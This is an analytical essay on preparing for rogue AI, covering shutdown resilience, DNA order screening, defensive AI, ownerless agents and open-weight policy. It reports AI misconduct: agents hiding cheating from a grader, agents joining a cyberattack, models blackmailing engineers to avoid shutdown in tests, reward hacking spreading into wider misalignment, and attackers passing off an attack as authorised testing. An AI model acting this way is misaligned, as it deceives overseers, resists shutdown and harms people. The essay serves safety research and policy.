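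These measures carry their own risks. If robots needed a new authorisation every 24 hours, a hijacked robot could work for a day at most, but a fault in the authorising system would stop every robot within a day, including those in hospitals. Whoever ran that system would have great power over the economy.

Gruetzemacher wants experts to list every condition that must hold for people to be able to regain control from a rogue AI. They could never be sure the list was complete, and a single omission might be enough for the AI to keep control. He admits that it is unclear which organisation could manage the project, and that many of the measures would achieve little unless most of the world adopted them.

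### Checking orders for DNA

Many scenarios of AI catastrophe involve engineered viruses, and Gruetzemacher suggests that governments monitor the equipment used to make them. An AI can design a virus, but somebody still has to physically produce it. Laboratories commonly buy custom DNA from specialist companies, which gives those companies a chance to stop a dangerous virus from being made. Before filling an order, a company can compare it with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. An expert can then review any suspicious order before it ships.

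Kapoor and Narayanan, the computer scientists who describe AI as a normal technology, argued in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands are brittle because they rely on a single barrier. Governments could at least partly enforce the rules against spreading nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They wrote that AI has no equivalent because the core techniques are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months.

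A biological weapon is closer to the nuclear case because an attacker needs physical material, but DNA is much easier to make than enriched uranium. A laboratory can buy a benchtop machine and make its own, or order harmless-looking fragments from several companies and join them together. An AI might also design a sequence that works like a known toxin without closely resembling it. Even if the companies that handle 90% of orders screen them, an attacker who can identify the other companies faces no screening. The law would have to cover every supplier, including the makers of benchtop machines, and many countries would need similar laws.

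### Making a shutdown survivable

The second kind of resilience reduces the harm caused by shutting down networks or power to stop an AI. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they know society can withstand it.

Suppose investigators report that a rogue AI is spreading through a region's networks and will kill 10,000 people unless the region shuts them down for ten days. In an unprepared region, the shutdown itself would kill 2,000 people: 1,200 through power cuts because engineers cannot run the grid without the network, 600 because pharmacies cannot reorder medicines, and 200 through shortages of food and clean water. On average, the shutdown would save lives only if the threat is more than 20% likely to be real.

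Now suppose the region has trained crews to operate the grid by hand and stored two weeks of food and a month's supply of essential medicines. The shutdown would kill 200 people instead of 2,000, so leaders could justify it once the threat was more than 2% likely to be real. If investigators needed a week to raise their confidence from 2% to 20%, the prepared region could act a week earlier. A swarm of agents growing by 10% a day would nearly double in that time.

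A lower threshold also means more false alarms. If leaders always acted on a 2% chance of a real threat, 49 out of 50 shutdowns would be unnecessary, and each would still kill 200 people. The public might well refuse to cooperate after the second or third. Preparation therefore doesn't make accurate detection less important.

Gruetzemacher would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no state has acted on their findings. He also worries about medicines and energy, particularly the supply of natural gas to cold countries in winter.

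Stored supplies also need protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"* describes an attack in October 2026 on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Many people suspected that the attackers had used AI, but nobody has publicly confirmed it. Researchers at the security company Claroty then found that AI could help them develop working attacks on the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6. A region could avoid this danger by storing tinned and dried food, but its insulin reserve would still need refrigerators, preferably ones not connected to the internet.

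Gruetzemacher argues that these preparations could also deter an AI from trying to take control, because it would be less sure of success and more likely to be shut down. This could work only on an AI that planned ahead, knew about the preparations and believed that people would use them. He notes that an AI expecting its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway. Deterrence might also lead an AI to hide what it is doing, as when the agents in OpenAI's July test tried to disguise their cheating from a grader.

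### Four layers of defence

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities. They observe that AI safety researchers largely treated the summer's incidents as a crisis for alignment. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), they reply that alignment cannot carry the whole weight of AI safety and propose four layers:

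1. **Alignment:** developers keep improving how well an AI's goals match what people intend.
2. **Control:** sandboxes, human oversight and real-time monitoring limit what an AI can do if alignment fails.
3. **Downstream defence:** organisations use their own AI to find and stop attacks by other AI systems.
4. **Resilience:** infrastructure operators and institutions plan how to recover from attacks that succeed.

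The attack on Hugging Face got past OpenAI's alignment and control measures. Downstream defence worked better, since Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion. The attack barely tested resilience, because no vital service went down.

Kapoor and Narayanan use "resilience" more narrowly than Gruetzemacher does, mainly to mean recovery. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. In their May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan blamed this partly on slow government in Washington. Resilience depends on ordinary policymaking done well, and politicians find it easier to justify imposing rules on AI companies than on society at large. They warned that governments that don't invest in resilience may be forced to adopt restrictions on AI that are more onerous and less effective.

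The *International AI Safety Report* supports their concern, finding that current efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. This is compatible with Gruetzemacher's view that resilience is more politically achievable than a slowdown in AI development, because a policy with few opponents can still make little progress. Hardly anyone objects to manual controls at power stations, for example, but few voters ask for them, and the cost of such resilience measures falls on thousands of utilities, hospitals and local authorities.

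RAND researchers suggest that individuals, companies and every level of government can help make society harder for a rogue AI to harm, just as they contributed to civil defence and to preparing for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The terrorism example is a little discouraging, because much of that preparation began only after the attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people.

### Repairing software as fast as AI finds flaws

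AI executives expect a cyberattack more than any other catastrophe, so much of a society's resilience depends on its software. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number they exploit has roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

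Finding an existing flaw in software gives its maintainers a chance to repair it before an attacker with a similar AI model finds it too, but this helps only if they make the repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reported VulnCheck's critical review of the public ledger in which Anthropic records flaws found by its AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, because some reports were probably recent and the ledger may not yet have shown every repair.

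Suppose the maintainers of a group of software projects receive 100 valid reports of security flaws a week and repair 80 flaws. Their backlog grows by 20 a week, or 1,040 a year. If AI triples the number of reports and helps the maintainers repair 120 flaws a week, the backlog grows by 180 a week, or 9,360 a year. If attackers' tools have improved just as much, attackers will find many of the same flaws before the maintainers repair them.

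Even a software fix protects only those who install it. On 20 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP announced an emergency update for two serious flaws. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. Over the previous few months, several security researchers had used AI to develop an attack on it. A team led by OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative developed the fixes, which were released the day after the announcement. The US National Security Agency urged website owners to install them immediately or take their sites offline until they could. After the announcement, the cloud company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety.

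The speed at which owners install security fixes greatly affects how many systems stay vulnerable. Suppose a million websites have a flaw. If half the remaining owners install the fix each day, fewer than 8,000 sites will still be vulnerable after a week. If half the remaining owners install it each month, about 850,000 will be. Factories, hospitals and water companies are often slow to install fixes because they cannot easily stop their equipment to update it.

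Maintainers could avoid some of this work by proving that whole classes of flaw are absent, as Claude did for parts of 123 software libraries. Owners would still have to install the verified versions.

### Using AI to defend against AI

People cannot check every line of code or watch every network for a swarm of AI agents, so defenders will need AI of their own. In an open letter, more than 100 technology, cybersecurity and financial firms urged governments, AI developers and security companies to give operators of critical infrastructure wider access to defensive AI. The advisers quoted in IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) thought the challenge was to use such tools to become better prepared in practice, which takes trained staff and sound basic security. For example, an AI that finds more flaws is of little use to a water company that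 has nobody to install the fixes.

Defenders can examine their own source code and internal records, which an outsider would have to steal. A developer can also let them use a new model before the public gets it. Suppose that model finds 1,000 flaws in a utility's software, and the utility has eight weeks before attackers obtain a similar one. The utility would have to repair 125 flaws a week to finish in time. At 50 a week, 600 would remain. The News International reports that Kapoor and Narayanan think prompt action could give defenders back the advantage in cybersecurity.

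Bengio made a broader case for defensive AI in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 essay in the Journal of Democracy. Since regulation might not prevent every rogue AI, he wanted a "Plan B" in which researchers would develop AI that could protect people from one. He proposed giving the work to a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries, under multilateral oversight. This would make it harder for one company or government to use the technology to seize power, and if one laboratory failed, the others could still protect people.

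Ball suggests that people might want more open-weight models for self-defence, which would spread the same kind of protection much more widely. A small hospital could run such a model without waiting for a laboratory's help, but an attacker could run it too. Bengio's plan gives fewer people access to the most dangerous tools, but the hospital might get them too late.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* identifies two disadvantages for defenders. The first is that a defensive AI has to obey laws that a hostile one can ignore. For example, a company's AI cannot legally break into a stranger's infected computer to clean it, even if that computer is attacking the company. The second is that defenders have to hold every domain in which a defeat could let an AI take over. If cybersecurity, biosecurity and physical infrastructure each have an independent 95% chance of holding, the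 chance that at least one fails is about 14%.

The proposed remedy is a "Swiss cheese" defence of several imperfect layers. If each domain has two independent layers, and each layer has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that both fail in any domain drops to less than 1%.

AI defenders may not provide that independence. A few companies make the leading models, often with similar training methods, so a trick that gets past one model may get past the others. An AI defender might also side with the attacker, much as hundreds of agents joined in the July attack. If it had wide access to a power grid, it could do more damage than an outsider if its goals were wrong or somebody hijacked it. Organisations can reduce these risks by using models from different developers, giving each one narrow permissions, and keeping some protections that don't use AI, such as physically separate networks.

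A more basic danger is that organisations will be tempted to remove human approval from their defences, because a defender that waits ten minutes for it will lose to an attack that takes seconds. If power companies, banks and armies all did this, people might give up control over much of society to protect it, which is one of the slow ways claim 4 could come true.

A society could limit the danger from defensive AI by letting it act alone only when people can quickly undo what it does, such as disconnecting a suspicious machine. Anything harder to reverse, such as a counterattack, would need a person's approval. Even then, an attacker might fake an intrusion so that a hospital's defences disconnect it from its suppliers. The hospital would need paper records and stored medicines to get through the interruption.

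Governments also have reason to treat rogue AI as a distinct threat in defence planning. They deter hostile states partly by threatening to retaliate, but a rogue AI has no territory or population to threaten. Unlike a storm, it can adapt to the response. It also depends on a continuous supply of computing power, which a human enemy does not, so a separate plan could identify who can cut off that supply and which services would fail as a result. In the first hours of an attack, though, officials may not know whether a human is directing it, so hospitals and power companies need emergency procedures that work in either case.

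## Should AI agents without owners be banned or given a legal place?

Claim 2, that some AI will keep running with no owner, would be true even of an agent that translated documents, paid for its servers and broke no law. Governments would still have to decide whether to shut it down. Ball wants the law to accommodate such agents and target criminal ones. Ben Hayum's report for CNAS focuses on preventing ownerless agents from arising or spreading. Their practical proposals overlap considerably but conflict on whether developers should publish model weights.

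### Ball's case against a ban

Ball expects politicians to want a full ban once they understand that ownerless agents exist. In Hyperdimensional, he argues that a ban would mostly be a mistake, because agents shut out of lawful work would turn to crime to pay for their compute. He compares it to the War on Drugs, which he thinks made the drug trade and its effects worse. He hopes instead that lawful agents will do useful work very cheaply, much as trees produce oxygen, because working is how they keep running.

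He thinks society may one day treat deliberately releasing such agents as a crime, so his position is compatible with a law that punishes the releaser but tolerates the agent. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want complete human control over AI reproduction, so they would presumably oppose both the release and the agent.

### How the identity scheme would work

Ball's alternative requires people to be able to tell one agent from another. It would work roughly as follows:

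1. Every agent has a unique identifier that never changes, much as an American keeps one Social Security number for life. Human users have identifiers too.
2. An agent with a human user shows that link when it contacts a business, orders a product or uses an online service. Everyone involved can see whose agent it is, and the user answers for negligent or malicious use.
3. An agent with no user is identifiable as ownerless, and may trade with anyone willing to deal with it.
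4. If an ownerless agent commits crimes, it goes on a blacklist. Legitimate businesses stop dealing with it, and the authorities freeze its assets.
5. Even a law-abiding ownerless agent faces limits on buying property and operating physical equipment. Ball doesn't want one to buy up the houses on his block and bulldoze them. An agent might be perfectly able to drive a bulldozer, but only one with a responsible human behind it would have permission.

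An agent could evade the last step by hiring a person. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform on which agents can already hire people for physical tasks. An agent barred from driving a bulldozer could pay somebody to drive it. The police could then at least question the driver, although the driver might not know that the customer was an AI.

Ball admits that nobody is close to building any of this. He expects the effort to fail if the US government leads it, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes. He thinks a start-up or non-profit might do better, with government as a partner. Whoever ran the scheme could cut an agent off from most of the economy, so it would need an appeals process. One reader of the essay noted that knowing who is accountable for a decision doesn't settle whether the decision was right.

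### What CNAS recommends

According to Digi24, Hayum wants developers and government agencies to test for sovereign agents and build secure environments for studying them. He also proposes a public-private working group and new laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems. He wants the United States to lead an international effort to limit the release of open-weight models, and he would make people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm those agents cause. Novosti reports that people who develop such agents would also be liable. Neither outlet mentions an outright ban.

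Both Ball and Hayum therefore rely on checks when an agent needs something from a business. A cloud company could use such a check to refuse every customer without a human behind it, or only those on a blacklist. If it refuses them all, a lawful agent has to pose as a human or pay one to open the account, and the company's records won't show which customers are agents. If the company accepts registered agents, a lawful one has no reason to hide what it is.

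The drawback is that registered agents could save money and multiply openly. A population growing by 0.3% a day, roughly the rate for freelance agents that barely cover their costs, would triple in a year and be more than 200 times larger after five. Hayum fears that such agents could spread irreversibly, and a blacklist might come too late if a large, established population changed its behaviour. The scheme could limit how many copies each registered agent may make, though Ball does not suggest this.

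### Is banning agents like banning drugs?

A ban on ownerless agents would create little black market in ordinary work, because clients could run much the same model directly, for example to translate a document. Drug prohibition creates a profitable illegal trade because many people want drugs and can't buy them legally, but few people would have a similar need to buy from an outlawed agent. An agent also stops running if it can't pay for its compute, and most of the documented agents that tried to support themselves in 2026 were losing money even without a ban.

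Ball's argument still holds for agents that could support themselves by crime. Suppose there are 1,000 ownerless agents, 100 of them criminal, and a ban drives 5% of the 900 lawful agents into crime while the rest shut down. That leaves 145 criminal agents, so the ban reduces crime only if it helps responders remove more than about 31% of them. It might, because a cloud company could close an ownerless agent's account without proving that the agent had done anything else wrong. If half the lawful agents turned to crime, the ban would have to help remove more than 80%.

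Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Researchers could find out by giving agents a lawful income in a sealed environment, taking it away and recording what they do. The test environments that Hayum recommends would suit this experiment well. If nearly all the agents shut down or looked for other lawful work, a ban would look much safer. If most of them began to steal, Ball would be right about what a ban does, but the result would also be a reason to worry about giving legal status to agents that obey the law only while doing so is profitable.

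### Blacklisting something that can copy itself

A blacklist deters an agent only if the agent would lose more income by being listed than it could make from crime. If online gig work pays only enough to cover an agent's compute, the agent would lose very little if legitimate clients stopped hiring it. An agent that can copy itself might lose even less, because it could pass its memory and money to a new copy, register the copy under a new identity and abandon the old one.

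Suppose an agent can make $500 from a fraud and hide the money, and there is a 20% chance that investigators trace the fraud to it. On average, the fraud is profitable unless getting caught costs the agent more than $2,500. An agent that has $240 in savings and can register again for free would lose only its savings if caught, which is an average loss of $48. Even that may be an overestimate because, as Qu and colleagues point out, nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the underlying system. The authorities would have to get exchanges and suppliers to refuse the agent's money.

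A deposit would work better. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could make an agent post a bond or carry insurance. If every new identity, including a fresh copy of an agent, required a bond of more than $2,500, held by somebody the agent didn't control, this fraud would no longer be profitable. But an agent with a surplus of 78 cents a day, like the freelancer in the earlier illustration, would need almost nine years to save that much. It would have to stay unregistered, which is what Ball is trying to avoid.

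Ball considers another way to deal with new identities, by tying them to the underlying model. For instance, if GPT-5.6 Sol turned out to be especially malicious, every ownerless agent running on it worldwide could go on the blacklist. He offers this partly as a thought exercise and accepts that the threshold would have to be much higher than one crime.

The threshold would also have to be a rate, because a count would penalise popular models. If a million ownerless agents ran on one model and one in 10,000 was criminal, that model would have 100 offenders. A model with 1,000 agents and a 5% crime rate would have only 50. Even with a rate, a saboteur could get a model blacklisted by releasing criminal agents that ran on it. And a law-abiding agent would have less reason to keep obeying the law, since its access to the economy would depend mostly on what thousands of others did.

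Ball thinks collective punishment would give the AI systems that will soon do most AI research a reason to align their successors well. This works only if those systems care whether later models can operate independently of humans, and their developers would probably see that concern as a warning sign. The companies would lose little, because the punishment wouldn't affect their paying customers' agents, which have owners. Someone could also slightly retrain and rename an open-weight model, and the scheme's operators would then have to decide whether it was still the same model.

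### When there is nobody to sue

Existing law deals with harmful software by finding whoever deployed it, as ITWeb observes. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers. But an ownerless agent might keep running for years after its creator stopped being involved, and its copies might change so much that a court could not trace the harm they did to any choice the creator made.

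Qu and colleagues discuss, as one remedy, giving agents limited legal personality, similar to a company's, so that victims have a defendant that holds assets. A victim could sue the agent, and a court could fine it or order it to stop, without implying that it has human rights. But people could exploit this by releasing an agent, collecting the profits and leaving the bankrupt agent to face the lawsuits. Qu and colleagues would therefore let courts seize the agent's funds, and would still hold liable anyone who materially enabled its deployment or benefited from it, especially if that person had left out required safeguards.

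Qu and colleagues describe agents that share a wallet with their developer and agents that send back part of their surplus as a kind of tax. In either case, investigators could trace the payments to find the beneficiary. They couldn't do this with an agent that keeps all its earnings.

Hayum's proposal to make releasers pay might well deter a company, or the well-resourced people who told Ball they planned to release swarms. It would work less well against someone with few assets. If an agent does $10 million of damage and its creator owns $100,000, the victims can recover at most 1% of their losses. Qu and colleagues add that people who act from ideology or malice may not care about legal risk at all, particularly if release is cheap and anonymous.

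Extending liability to model developers would also conflict with American policy. The White House's national framework for AI recommends that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully, according to an April 2026 summary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A state that followed this advice could still take legal action against the person who released an agent. It is less clear whether the state could hold the developer liable if the agent later committed a crime on nobody's behalf, since there might be no third party whose use was unlawful.

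### What happens to anonymous speech?

Ball insists that any identity system must preserve anonymous speech, which he considers essential to free expression. But he would not allow anonymity for some activities, such as renting large amounts of computing power or ordering synthetic DNA. For social media, he suggests that the system could confirm that a human created an account without revealing who that person is.

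In principle, a trusted body could check a person's identity once and issue a digital credential that proves only that its holder is human. To stop one person from opening a thousand accounts, the credential could produce a different code for each website, so that a site could recognise a repeat visitor but two sites could not use the codes to identify a visitor they shared. But if the issuing body kept a record of which codes belong to whom, a government could demand the record and a hacker could steal it. People could also sell or lend their credentials to agents, so a credential would show only that some human had agreed to the account.

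Ball's rule that an agent must show whose it is could also make it harder to speak anonymously. A dissident who typed a post by hand could stay anonymous, but one who asked an agent to translate and publish the same post might have to give the website a name. As more people write and publish through agents, anonymity would protect less and less of what they say. The system could instead let the agent prove that it belongs to a verified person, and keep the name sealed unless a court ordered its release. This would weaken step 2 of the scheme a little, because the other party to a transaction would no longer know whose agent it was dealing with.

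### Would more open-weight models help or hurt?

No company can withdraw a model from an ownerless agent that runs on published weights, so Hayum has a strong reason to want limits on open models. A limit that cut the number of ownerless agents from 10,000 to 100 would be well worth having, even though claim 2 would still be true. This weakens Ball's reply that no ban on open models can prevent something inevitable, and Ball himself does not think the number is inevitable.

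His suggestion that more open models might help people defend themselves has better support. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Hugging Face investigated the July attack with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai because it could not rely on an American one. AI Central's *Agents Attack* explains that commercial models had refused to process the attackers' files because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, told Gallagher and colleagues that the other open models with comparable coding ability were Chinese too, and called for wider access to AI for cyber defence.

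But this shows only that defenders need a capable model that will cooperate. A company could meet that need by approving hospitals, banks and software firms in advance and turning off the relevant safeguards for them. If this gave defenders access within minutes during an emergency, they would have little need for published weights. Ball's argument would be much stronger if approval took days or reached only large organisations.

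The safeguards on published models are also poor. In August 2026, CNAS summarised five US government reports on Chinese open-weight models. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government is more limited evidence. AI Central reports that the attackers used two freely available agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, to compromise 85 user accounts and extract more than 2,500 personnel records. But a framework is the software around a model, and it can run on a model whose weights are secret. The attackers got past the models' safeguards by describing the operation as authorised security testing, so they did not need to alter any weights.

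International limits would need China's cooperation, since Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on advanced AI, including the weights of some of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports thresholds such as two trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) or a place among the world's top ten. The commerce ministry said one aim was to keep AI under human control. Exporters had to start registering the listed technologies at once. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls this requirement unprecedented and interprets it as a way to collect information before deciding what to license.

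China's draft AI export controls show that a government will consider restricting openness even when its companies have gained a great deal from it. The controls may not restrict much, because technology already in the public domain is exempt and other open-source exports could receive licences automatically. The draft's high thresholds would also miss smaller models that might still keep an ownerless agent running. The consultation ran until 15 November, and Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the final rules will determine which transfers need approval.

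Investigations of the next few incidents could settle much of the dispute. Limits on publishing weights would look worthwhile if ownerless agents needed recently published models to cover their costs, and pointless if they could get by on models that had been public for years. Ball's case would be stronger if victims repeatedly had to turn to open models because commercial ones refused to help, and if those open models let small organisations stop attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

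CFG's *Beyond the binary* rejects the choice between fully open and fully closed models. One compromise would be to delay a new model's publication for several months, so that defenders could use it to repair their systems before attackers could download it.

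## Does planning for rogue AI require believing it is inevitable?

Planning for rogue AI is justified as long as a harmful incident is likely enough, and preparation would reduce the damage enough, to be worth the cost. Ball argues that new institutions are needed because rogue AI is inevitable, but a government could build them without accepting his premise. The premise matters more for deciding how much to spend, and whether to keep spending on prevention.

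### What the premise changes

If a rogue AI incident would cost $1 trillion, preparations that cut the damage by 20% would save $200 billion. Those preparations are worth up to $200 billion if the incident is certain, $20 billion if it has a 10% chance of happening, and $2 billion if it has a 1% chance. Believing the incident is inevitable therefore justifies a larger budget, but some budget is justified even if the incident is unlikely.

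The size of the budget determines which measures a government can justify. Training crews to run power grids by hand might cost $5 billion and prevent a tenth of the original damage, while a backup communications network might cost $60 billion and prevent another tenth. At a 10% chance of an incident, each measure is worth $10 billion, so only the training is worth its cost. The network is worth buying only if the chance is above 60%. People who disagree about the odds can therefore agree to train the crews now and argue only about the network.

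In these sums, a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion counts as no worse than a certain loss of $100 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, which is why they buy insurance even though premiums exceed the average payout. An opinion essay in The Jakarta Post in September 2026 applied this reasoning to AI, arguing that "preparation must precede certainty" when the possible outcomes are systemic and irreversible. It added that by the time people could confirm that AI had become an independent intelligence, the economy might depend on it too heavily for anyone to switch it off.

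### If prevention could do nothing

A simple formula shows what strict inevitability would imply:

Expected loss = p(x) · L(y)

Here x is spending on prevention, y is spending on response and resilience, p is the chance of an incident and L is the damage it would do. Another dollar of prevention is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. If p is 1 regardless of x, prevention never reduces the loss, and the whole budget should go to response and resilience.

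Prevention can still be valuable if rogue AI is likely but not inevitable. Cutting the chance of a $1 trillion incident from 90% to 80% saves $100 billion on average, the same as cutting it from 20% to 10%. The value of prevention depends on how much it can reduce the probability, and a pessimist may think a large reduction is possible.

Prevention and preparation make each other slightly less valuable. If an incident would cause $1 trillion in damage and has a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is $100 billion. Halving the chance would save $50 billion, and cutting the damage by 20% would save $20 billion. Doing both would save $60 billion rather than $70 billion, because preparation saves nothing when prevention has already stopped the incident. This is a reason to adjust the two budgets, but not to abandon either.

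The formula also represents rogue AI as a single event that either happens or doesn't. Ball reasons similarly in Hyperdimensional when he concludes that because ownerless agents are inevitable, no regulation "will solve the problem". Even if a first incident is certain, prevention can change how many more follow, how soon they happen and how capable the systems involved are.

If incidents happen independently at an average rate of ten per decade, the chance of at least one in a decade is 99.995%. Prevention that reduced the average to four would lower that chance only to about 98%. But if each incident costs $100 billion, the same prevention would cut the expected damage from $1 trillion to $400 billion. Someone who looked only at the chance of at least one incident would conclude that the prevention had achieved almost nothing.

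Delaying an incident can also be valuable. If preparations would cut the damage from a $1 trillion incident by 20% next year, but by 50% after five years of work, postponing the incident for those five years would save $300 billion. This assumes that the agent would be no more dangerous when it arrived. If agents improve faster than defences, delay might save nothing, unless prevention also keeps the most capable models under control.

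The balance is different again for claim 4, that humanity will lose control for good. As Gruetzemacher points out, no response can help once control is impossible to regain, so any useful work has to happen before then. Even someone who is certain that ownerless agents will exist (claim 2) and do serious harm (claim 3) therefore has good reason to spend money on preventing a permanent loss of control.

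### Would planning weaken prevention?

Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because someone else will bear the consequences. A driver with full insurance may be less careful about where to park. Similarly, AI companies may be less careful if they expect governments to contain any AI that escapes, and politicians may feel less pressure to regulate those companies.

In the example with a 10% chance of an incident, preparations that cut the damage by 20% would raise the expected loss above the original $100 billion if complacency pushed the chance above 12.5%. Preparations that halved the damage would raise the expected loss only if complacency more than doubled the chance. Nobody has measured how much complacency planning for rogue AI would cause.

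There is some evidence that talk of inevitability discourages prevention. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, dismissed a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen", although he thought superhuman AI might be a couple of years away. Two of the witnesses, Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a letter asking for such a pause.

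Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out slowing AI down. But Blumenthal also compared AI development to a gold rush with few law enforcers, which suggests that he was making a forecast about competition and politics. A thematic analysis of hearings cannot establish which belief led him to rule out a slowdown. The hearings were about AI in general, and they do not show that preparing for an accident makes politicians less willing to prevent one. They are better evidence against assuming inevitability than against planning.

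Leach also notices a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Its representatives described AI as unstoppable, yet warned that anything more than light regulation might cause AI development to stagnate. If regulation can slow AI that much, it can presumably affect how many dangerous systems companies build.

Supporters of planning reply that resilience is easier to agree on than a pause, so governments can make progress on it while they argue about the rest. There is also little prevention policy for it to displace. In September 2026, Axios described the White House's system for reviewing new models as voluntary, with up to 30 days of early access for the government. Gruetzemacher's own account suggests, though, that some resilience measures are politically easier than others. He thinks governments could introduce automatic circuit breakers with little political difficulty, but that preparing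 to shut down networks or power against a hostile AI would be much harder politically.

Resilience is easy to agree on, and that could be a problem, because a politician who has paid for food stores and backup generators can claim to have dealt with rogue AI without confronting any AI company. One remedy is to make developers pay towards the preparations in proportion to the risks they create. Careless companies would then pay more, which would restore some of the incentive to be careful that public protection had removed.

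The other reply is Gruetzemacher's argument that credible containment deters attacks, so preparation might make them less likely as well as less damaging. In the example, if deterrence reduced the chance of an incident from 10% to 9%, the expected loss with preparation would fall from $80 billion to $72 billion. But deterrence does not prevent accidents, and nobody has shown that it would work on an AI, so it would be unwise to count on it to offset complacency.

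### Predictions that help to come true

A prediction can help bring about what it predicts. If every government believes that the others will never agree to slow down, none will try, and the belief will prove correct. But a frightening prediction may persuade people to prevent what it describes.

Writing about rogue AI could also help bring it about, because language models learn from text that includes science fiction, safety research and essays on the subject. A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and is later trained to behave as an assistant. If most of the AI systems described in the pretraining text deceive people and resist shutdown, the model may learn to predict that an AI assistant will do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

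*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) was the first controlled study of the idea. It compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

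The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, tested whether any effect extended to situations the documents had not covered. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

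| Text used in pretraining | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary discussion of AI seems to have made the model worse, since removing it reduced misaligned choices in both sets. Adding more stories of misaligned AI had a much smaller effect, and the increase in misaligned choices did not extend to the new scenarios. The increase also disappeared after further training as an assistant, and that model then chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. It persisted, however, in some versions that received the stories only near the end of pretraining. The positive stories had a large and lasting benefit. After the same assistant training, and with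 an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

Tice and colleagues used small models and had them choose between two written answers rather than act. They could not afford to repeat the training from different random starting points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also tested stories in which AI systems misbehave, rather than forecasts that some AI will inevitably go rogue. One essay like Ball's would be a tiny fraction of a model's training data.

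Anthropic found a similar benefit in a more capable model. In earlier tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) attributes this behaviour largely to the pretrained model and reports that later safety training failed to correct it. In one experiment, training on both documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow and stories about admirable AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Because Anthropic used the two together, the result does not show how much the stories contributed. Anthropic also reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. However, later Claude models broke into real systems in 2026.

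How a model interprets its own misconduct may also matter. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers in which models that learned to cheat for reward became misaligned more generally. The wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers added documents that separated this cheating from the idea of being a bad AI. But Tice and colleagues found that their positive stories did not prevent a similar spread of misbehaviour, so developers cannot rely on such stories to undo the effects of bad training. OpenAI's training had directly rewarded some of the conduct behind the Hugging Face attack, which is a more obvious cause of the attack than anything the agents had read.

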